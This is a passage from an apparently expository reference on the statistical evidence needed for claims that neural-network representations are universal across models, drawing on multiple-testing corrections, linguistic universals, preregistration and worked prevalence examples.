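How to correct for multiple tests depends on how many models must have the property. Benjamini and Heller's *Screening for Partial Conjunction Hypotheses* (2008) sets out a general method, the partial conjunction test. To show that at least *u* of *n* models have the property, the researcher must reject the hypothesis that fewer than *u* do. In one version, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the *u*-th one by *n* − *u* + 1.

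Suppose 12 models have these p-values: 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0008, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.08.

| Claim | p-value used | Multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 model has the property | 0.0001 | 12 | 0.001 |
| At least 6 | 0.003 | 7 | 0.021 |
| At least 10 | 0.015 | 3 | 0.045 |
| At least 11 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.060 |
| All 12 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.080 |

Eleven of the 12 models pass at the 5% level, but the data support only the claim that at least ten have the property. The researcher can test the claims in the table from top to bottom and stop at the first one that fails, without any further correction.

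A claim that at least one model has the property requires the ordinary Bonferroni correction, because any of the 12 tests could pass by luck. A claim that all the models have it requires no correction, but every test must pass on its own. If even one model lacks the property, the claim can succeed only if that model passes by luck, and the chance of this is at most 5% however many other models are tested.

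One of the two claims is also much easier to support than the other. Ince and colleagues argue that two significant people out of five are stronger evidence of an effect somewhere in the population than a significant average from 50 people with a p-value of 0.008. They give a p-value of 0.0012 for two out of five, but this is the chance of three or more false positives. The chance of two or more is 0.023, so the comparison holds only for three out of five. Even so, a few significant results can rule out the possibility that nobody has the effect, while a single nonsignificant result is enough to block the claim that everyone in the sample has it.

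This version of the partial conjunction test works even when the models are related, but it applies only to the models in the study. Even if all 12 pass, the lower limit on prevalence in the wider population is only 77% or 78%, and it is lower if the models are related.

### Related languages

Linguists have proposed many universals of grammar, often in the form "if a language has X, it also has Y". For example, languages that put the verb after the object, as in "Alex the ball catches", tend to have postpositions, which work like English prepositions but follow the noun. Such universals can have exceptions, as long as the pattern is much more common than expected by chance.

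Languages inherit features from their ancestors and borrow them from their neighbours, so they can't all be counted as independent cases. Suppose one ancient language had two features and passed both on to 50 descendants, while another had neither and also has 50 descendants. The two features would be perfectly correlated across the 100 descendants, but there would be only two independent cases. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889 about a comparison of marriage customs in different societies. The same problem arises when comparing models descended from one pretrained model.

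The traditional remedy was to sample widely separated languages, as Conalti's *Enduring patterns in the world's languages* notes. In *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025) instead used as many languages as possible and modelled how they are related. They tested 191 proposed universals on a database of 2,430 languages, with a median of 1,679 languages per test.

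Verkerk and colleagues first ignored the relationships between languages, and 174 of the universals (91%) passed. When they added terms to the model that allow related or neighbouring languages to be similar for reasons unconnected with the universal, only 89 (47%) still passed. The failures probably include some real universals, because a test that allows for shared ancestry has fewer independent cases and therefore less power. But Verkerk and colleagues conclude that many of the proposed universals are artefacts of treating related languages as independent.

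For the 89 survivors, they also tested whether the two features change together over time. They placed the languages on a family tree and compared two models of how the features changed. In the first, each feature appears and disappears independently of the other. In the second, the rate at which a language gains or loses one feature depends on whether it has the other. This test relies on changes along the branches of the tree, so 50 languages that kept what they inherited add little evidence. The second model was clearly better for 60 universals, or 31% of the original 191.

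| Type of universal | Tested | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (a rarer form implies a more common one) | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Links between two word orders | 65 | 24 (37%) |
| Links between word order and another part of grammar | 72 | 8 (11%) |
| Other | 24 | 4 (17%) |

One claim of the first type is that no language has a special form for exactly two things unless it has a plural. Very general claims, such as one about every prefix and suffix in a language, did poorly in all four groups, but many specific claims failed too.

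The family tree is uncertain, so Verkerk and colleagues repeated the analysis on 100 versions of it. They also tried a simpler control that records only which family a language belongs to. With this control, only 67 of the 89 universals passed, but the two methods' strength estimates for all 191 had a rank correlation of 0.93. As with universal neurons, the number of passes was much less stable than the underlying measurements.

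Whether a proposed universal held up in later tests did not depend on the size or geographic bias of the original sample of languages. Small convenience samples were good enough to suggest universals, including many that hold up, but they were much less reliable for establishing them, since about two-thirds of the proposals failed at least one later test.

### Models can be retrained

Researchers who study neural networks can get an independent case by training a new model from random weights, if they have the budget. Linguists can't rerun the history of a language family to see whether the same grammar would develop again. Neural network researchers can also change one factor at a time. If they think attention type explains an exception, they can train two models that differ only in that, while a psychologist who blames a failed replication on culture can't assign people to cultures at random.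 Researchers therefore have less excuse for attributing an exception to a hidden moderator without testing it, at least in small models.

Repeating a psychology experiment is informative even with the same participants, because people get tired, remember earlier trials and differ from day to day, whereas repeating an analysis on an exact copy of a model mostly checks the code. Researchers can run a model on millions of inputs, or change its activations and observe the effect on its output. They can therefore measure a single model far more precisely than a person, but these extra measurements don't increase the number of models studied.

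The population of models is also harder to define than the population of languages. There are about 7,000 languages, which linguists did not create to test their theories, whereas the number of possible neural networks is unlimited and anyone can add thousands of similar ones by fine-tuning a popular model. A developer could also deliberately train a network to lack a property. The prevalence of a property among "all language models" therefore has no fixed value until someone specifies which models count and how much weight each family gets.

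Linguists have to infer the family trees of languages, whereas a developer knows exactly which model a fine-tuned version came from. But models with no common parent may have learned from much of the same web text, or from each other's outputs, much as neighbouring languages borrow from each other. Linguists can use distance on a map as a rough measure of contact. Outside researchers have no comparable measure for models, because companies often keep their training data secret.

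Training models from scratch on separate data would remove this overlap, but it is affordable only for fairly small models. At the largest scale, researchers can study only the few language models that companies have already trained, and researchers depend on the same kinds of statistical control that linguists use.

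## What the cases share and what evidence a universality claim should require

The table compares one study from each of the seven groups of claims. "Selection" here means any search for the best layer, neuron or match before computing the reported score.

| Study | Unit counted | Null baseline | Correction for selection | Independence of the models | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal neurons in GPT-2 | Neurons in one copy | Random blends of neurons | Same best-match search on the blends | Five seeds of one design | One model's higher share left open |
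| Vision and language models, 1,024 items | Pairs of models | Shuffled captions | Best layers chosen again in every shuffle | 3 language and 5 vision families | None, because scores are graded |
| Vision and language models, larger collections | Neighbours in common per query | Chance overlap, *k*/*n* | Best layers chosen again at each size | 13 language families, mostly one vision family | Narrower claim |
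| Shared weight subspaces | Models | Leftover directions, in one collection | Some models left out of the subspace | Mostly descendants of a few parents | Blamed on too few models |
| Shared dimensions in vision models | Dimensions, by degree | Shuffled images, untrained networks | Matching repeated in every shuffle | 162 models, over half trained on ImageNet | None, because scores are graded |
| Concept directions | Trials, later models | Layers of similar depth | None for the ways of splitting the models | 8 families | Explained afterwards, then mostly withdrawn |
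| Effective depth | Models | Idealised model, random weights | Not needed, one score per model | 6 families | Same rescaling for every model |

Gurnee and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues, and Mahner and colleagues handled selection best, because each group ran the same search on its baseline as on the real data. A later study by You and colleagues applied the Gröger group's shuffling procedure to all of its measures, so the practice is already spreading. Repeating the search on a baseline takes more computing time but requires no new models.

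The cases are weakest on independence. Most of the large model counts come from a single design or a few families. Apart from models that differ only in their random seed, the models are convenience samples, chosen because they were public. A large count can't make up for a weak baseline. The weight study has by far the most models, but it often lacks a comparison that would show what the shared directions add.

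The cases differ most in how they treat exceptions. Gahtan and colleagues applied the same correction to every model, while Kaushik and colleagues explained weak results after seeing them, as did Henry. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats differences between perceptual systems as findings. It accepts that shared representations exist but argues that systematic differences contradict strong claims of universality.

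### Standards already proposed

Several recent papers propose standards for claims about a model's internals. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that such claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, reproducible if the method behind it finds the same mechanism across runs and despite small disturbances, and predictive if it specifies in advance how the model should behave under new conditions. None of the four families of methods they rated met all three standards.

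| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which predict through concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A single rating can hide a lot of variation. Sparse autoencoders are rated as failing on reproducibility, for instance, but when Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 of them on GPT-2, about half the features recurred in at least 95% of runs. The ratings also apply to methods rather than to claims, and even a perfectly reproducible method can produce a claim that holds for only one model.

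Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to state three things. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The intervention class is the set of changes to the model used to measure that quantity. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

They also distinguish three kinds of evidence. If a probe can predict from a model's activations whether the model will refuse a request, the activations are associated with refusal. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, they have a causal effect. Neither result shows that the model would have refused a particular request if its activations had been different. That is a counterfactual claim, which is much harder to support.

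In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used a language model to classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the strength of each claim's wording with the strength of its method. For about 53% of the claims, the wording could suggest more than the method supports. One common pattern was generalising a finding beyond the inputs tested. The figure is rough, because rerunning the same model with a fixed prompt gave 42%. Agreement among seven language models about the strength of the wording also fell below the level the researchers had set in advance. They warn against taking the figure as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

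This vocabulary is useful for universality claims. The estimand would be the prevalence of a property in a stated population of models. The equivalence class would specify what counts as the same property, for example whether two sets of directions match if one can be rotated onto the other. But even a well-designed intervention in one model tests the property only in that model.

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating claims on five dimensions:

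- attribution faithfulness: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions;
- completeness: how much of the behaviour the identified components account for;
- stability: whether the result survives changes that should not matter;
- causal validity: whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific;
- human interpretability: whether the explanation helps people to predict or repair the model.

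Stability comes closest to universality. It covers different seeds for the interpretability method, different settings and paraphrased inputs. One proposed measure divides the range of results over all reasonable settings by their average. For the three cut-offs that Nandan and colleagues used at the end of training, this gives (11.33 − 2.41)/6.48 = 1.38, so the range is larger than the average share of universal neurons.

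The protocol's first step is to name the model and the behaviour of interest, and none of its five dimensions measures how many other models share the result. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and that a full evaluation could require too many resources for large studies.

### A graded standard

These proposals leave open how many and what kinds of models a universality claim needs. The next table presents this reference's own proposed standard, which has four grades, from claims about retrained copies of one design to claims about every model in a class.

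| | One design | One family | Several families | All models of a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Every network that one training recipe could produce from different seeds | A dated list of separately trained models | A dated list of families, with limits on type, size and release date | A definition that outsiders can apply to any model, including future ones |
| Sampling rule | Random seeds, with none dropped after scoring | Every listed model or a random draw, with fine-tuned versions counted under their parent | One random model per family, or equal weight for each family | As for several families, plus small models trained to vary architecture, data and objective |
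| Null baseline | Shuffled inputs and untrained copies | The same, for every size | The same, for every design | The same, for every architecture in the class |
| Correction | Repeat the whole search in every shuffle | The same, plus a test for "at least *u* of *n*" | The same, plus a correction for every grouping tried on the exceptions | The same, plus several methods of analysis for each model |
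| Prevalence | Share of seeds, with a lower limit | Share of the listed models | Share of families, with a lower limit | Share of families, with a lower limit |
| Held-out models | 5 new seeds for "most", 29 for "nearly all" | Listed models not used for exploration, then the next release | 5 new families for "most", 29 for "nearly all" | 59 new families, or a proof whose assumptions researchers have checked |

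The numbers in the last row come from the lower limit on prevalence when every model passes a test with a 5% false-pass rate. The limit is 53% for 5 models, about 90% for 29 and 95% for 59. The numbers also depend on reading "most" as more than half and "nearly all" as about 90%, which is a convention. Failures are acceptable if the sample is larger. A claim about most models needs 8 models if one fails and 11 if two fail, and a claim about nearly all needs 46 if one fails. Researchers have to fix the sample size in advance, because adding models until the limit is high enough is another form of selection.

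The baseline also depends on the claim. If the claim is only that an architecture has a certain geometry, untrained networks are part of the population the claim covers, so they can't serve as a baseline.

A model family is often small enough to test completely. If a developer trained nine sizes of a model and all nine have the property, a claim about those nine has no sampling error. It is still uncertain whether retrained copies or future releases would have the property. Retraining one size with a few different seeds would show how much of the variation between sizes is due to the seed.

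Held-out models matter because researchers inevitably adjust their methods to the models they have. Shi and colleagues fixed their plans for LLaMA, OpenLLaMA and Pythia before downloading any new weights, and made their predictions before computing any similarities involving the new models. But those families were already a few years old, and other groups had published results on some of them, so a model that doesn't exist yet would be a stricter test.

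*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses p-hacking by researchers who use a language model to label data and adjust the prompt until the labels support a desired conclusion. It proposes that researchers explore freely on current models, preregister the analysis, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

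One study tested whether checking an effect on another model guards against false results. It built two tasks with no real effect and tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four providers. When a configuration produced a false effect in one model, the effect failed to appear in the next model 74% of the time on one task and 73% on the other. In the preregistered part of the study, seven configurations had produced a false effect in the previous model, and six of them did not produce it in the new one. When all the models came from a single provider, false effects still failed to appear in the next model at least 50% of the time.

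The preregistration must define eligible models precisely enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. It also needs rules for new families and for abandoning a model that gives unusable output. A study of representations would also have to require public weights. Testing one new model mainly protects against tuning the method to models already studied. If that model passes a test with a 5% false-pass rate, the lower confidence limit on prevalence is still zero, so a claim about most families needs passes on five new releases, each from a different family.

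An exception counts as a failure at every grade until its explanation has correctly predicted new exceptions. Reports should also separate planned tests from observations. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during training, lists every preregistered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. It had defined seven conditions as falsifying, and two of them occurred. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) calls counts such as "5 of 6 models" descriptive because it used only one set of trained weights for each ImageNet model.

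Few existing results reach these sample sizes. Gurnee and colleagues compared their reference model with four other copies, one fewer than "most" requires. Henry's eight families would be enough for "most" if no more than one failed. The 96 autoencoders are enough for "nearly all", but only for autoencoders of one design on one layer of GPT-2.

### A worked example: ten passes out of twelve

Suppose a researcher tests 12 language models for a property and ten pass. If the test has a 5% false-pass rate and always detects the property, the prevalence formula gives

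(0.833 − 0.05)/0.95 = 82%.

For 12 independent models, the lower limit would be 54%, enough for a claim about most models.

Now suppose that each model has 32 layers, and the researcher counted a model as passing if any layer passed at the 5% level. With independent layers, the false-pass rate of this uncorrected search is 81%, or 0.806 before rounding, and the estimate becomes

(0.833 − 0.806)/0.194 = 14%.

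The lower limit is then zero. Even if none of the 12 models had the property, ten or more would pass 58% of the time.

Real layers are correlated, which lowers the false-pass rate but makes it hard to know. If the 32 layers carried as much information as eight independent ones, the rate would be 34% and the estimated prevalence 75%. The same ten passes can therefore give prevalence estimates from 14% to 82%, depending on how correlated the layers are, which the researcher hasn't measured.

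*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows the effect of correlation in a simpler case. Comparing four equally good models in pairs takes six tests, which would have a 26% chance of at least one false positive if they were independent. In simulations the rate was 19%, because the tests shared models. A Bonferroni correction reduced it to 4%. Correlated inputs are a separate problem. When the test questions came in related groups, ignoring the groups made the standard errors too small by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1.

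To correct the count of ten, the researcher has to rerun the search on shuffled data for each model, as Gröger and colleagues did, and count again, because no formula can adjust the count after the fact. Some of the ten models may then fail.

The calculation also changes if the 12 models come from five families. Suppose the families have four, three, two, two and one members. If scores within a family had a correlation of 0.5, the 12 models would carry about as much information as six independent ones. Giving each family equal weight, the estimate depends on where the two failures are (again with a 5% false-pass rate):

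| The two models that fail | Average pass share per family | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the family of four | 90% | 89% |
| Both members of a family of two | 80% | 79% |
| One from a family of two, and the family with one member | 70% | 68% |

These estimates are close to the original 82% but much less certain. In the middle row, four families pass and one fails, so the lower limit on prevalence among families is only 31%. The same 12 models and ten passes no longer support the claim about most models.

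The best next step would be to use the 12 models to choose one relative depth, such as two-thirds of the way through the network, then test only that depth in five new families. Without a search over layers, the 5% false-pass rate would apply again. If all five passed, the lower limit would be 53%.

### A preregistered rule and a negative verdict

Written rules are useful only if researchers follow them when the result is disappointing. Sion (2026) did so in *Before the Choice*, a study of whether a language model represents the option it is about to reject.

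Each puzzle in the study describes a small network of states in words, and the model must choose between actions A and B, which lead down separate paths. Sion recorded the activations of Gemma-4-31B-it just before it answered. A probe then had to identify, from six candidates, the state two steps along the path the model did not choose. The probe scored a point only if it was right on both puzzles in a related pair, which independent guessing would achieve 1 time in 36, or 2.8%.

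The preregistered rule required the probe to beat each of four simpler methods, with the whole 95% interval for the difference above zero. Sion also set a minimum sample, sealed the test puzzles, and opened them once. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020, while a method that used only seven features of the text and the model's choice scored 0.195. The probe beat only one of the four methods, so the hypothesis did not meet its criterion. Sion had reason to expect this, because the probe had done about equally badly on the development puzzles, but ran the test unchanged.

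Sion then looked into the reasons, labelling this work exploratory. The original probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt explicitly mentions, so its failure was weak evidence about what the model represents. An improved probe scored 0.69 on development puzzles, but a method that identified the corresponding state on the chosen path and then picked the only other candidate scored 0.82. The improved probe's score was therefore no evidence that the model represents the rejected path separately.

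Sion redesigned the puzzles to prevent this shortcut. The new probe passed two positive controls, which are tests on information that the activations should contain. On the rejected path, it scored 0.521 (p = 0.18), where guessing gives 0.5. Sion stopped because even a new test with about 600 groups of puzzles would have had only about 35% power to detect an effect that small.

Unlike Henry's falsification criterion, Sion's rule gave an unambiguous verdict. But it lacked a positive control, so the negative verdict applies only to that probe and does not show that the representation is absent. The verdict also covers only one model. Three others had failed a preliminary test of whether they could solve the puzzles, so a universality claim based on this design would cover only models that can solve them.

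### Objections to a stricter standard

There may be too few independent families of large language models to meet the standard. This applies to claims of "nearly all", which need 29 families even with no exceptions, and probably to every claim about a whole class. Smaller numbers still support useful claims. If all eight families in Henry's collection had passed a test with a 5% false-pass rate, the lower limit would have been 67%, and for the 13 families in Koepke and colleagues' study it would have been 78%. These figures assume that the families are independent, which is doubtful when they are trained on much of the same web text. A shortage of families is a reason to make a narrower claim, since it does not make the existing families more informative.

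Only a few companies could afford to retrain the largest models, but retraining small models is already routine. Bali and colleagues trained 50 copies of most of their designs, and the retrained copies of GPT-2 and Pythia are public. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) trained ten networks for each condition, with new starting weights and new connections each time, and treated each network as one data point. It also corrected for multiple comparisons across all 39 tests, and 25 remained significant.

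Researchers can reduce the work further by testing a few copies first. If only half of the possible copies had a property, at least one of the first five would lack it 97% of the time, so a false claim that nearly all copies have it would usually fail early. Researchers who can't do a second training run can still make a claim about the model they studied.

A third objection is that fixed rules would discourage the kind of open-ended search that found curve detectors. The standard applies only to the claim, so researchers can still explore freely as long as they set aside some data and models until the end. Linguists found many lasting universals in small convenience samples, and Thomas and colleagues allow unlimited exploration on current models.

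Recent studies suggest that preregistration and held-out testing are manageable, even for small teams. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models that predict the motion of fluids, used three preregistrations and opened every held-out dataset exactly once. In the later two studies, the software blocked access to the data unless the preregistration was on record and unchanged. Sion's whole series cost about four dollars in cloud computing. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) found the reverse of its preregistered prediction. Because the preregistered rule had also fixed how large an effect would matter, the reversal is more credible than one found in an open-ended search.

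The objection has some merit when a rule is fixed too early. Sion's first probe was not sensitive enough for its failure to be informative, and more exploration might have revealed this before the confirmatory test. A preregistration should therefore include a positive control, with a rule that the main test counts only if the control passes.

Proving a mechanism can sometimes make sampling unnecessary. For example, swapping two neurons, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged. This follows from the arithmetic, so nobody needs to check it in 59 model families. A proof is most useful when its assumptions can be verified directly from the architecture.

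Most theorems about learned representations, including the convergence theorems from Huh and colleagues and from the revised weight-subspace paper, also make assumptions about training or data. Researchers still have to find out how many real networks satisfy those assumptions. This is another question about prevalence, although it may be easier to answer than the original one.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that if large models do learn universal mechanisms, their shared behaviour should depend mainly on what all such models have in common, and should therefore have a simpler description than any single model. This is a good reason to look for a theory, but it isn't evidence of universality, because the argument assumes universality as a premise. A theory would provide evidence if it correctly predicted which new models have a property and which do not.
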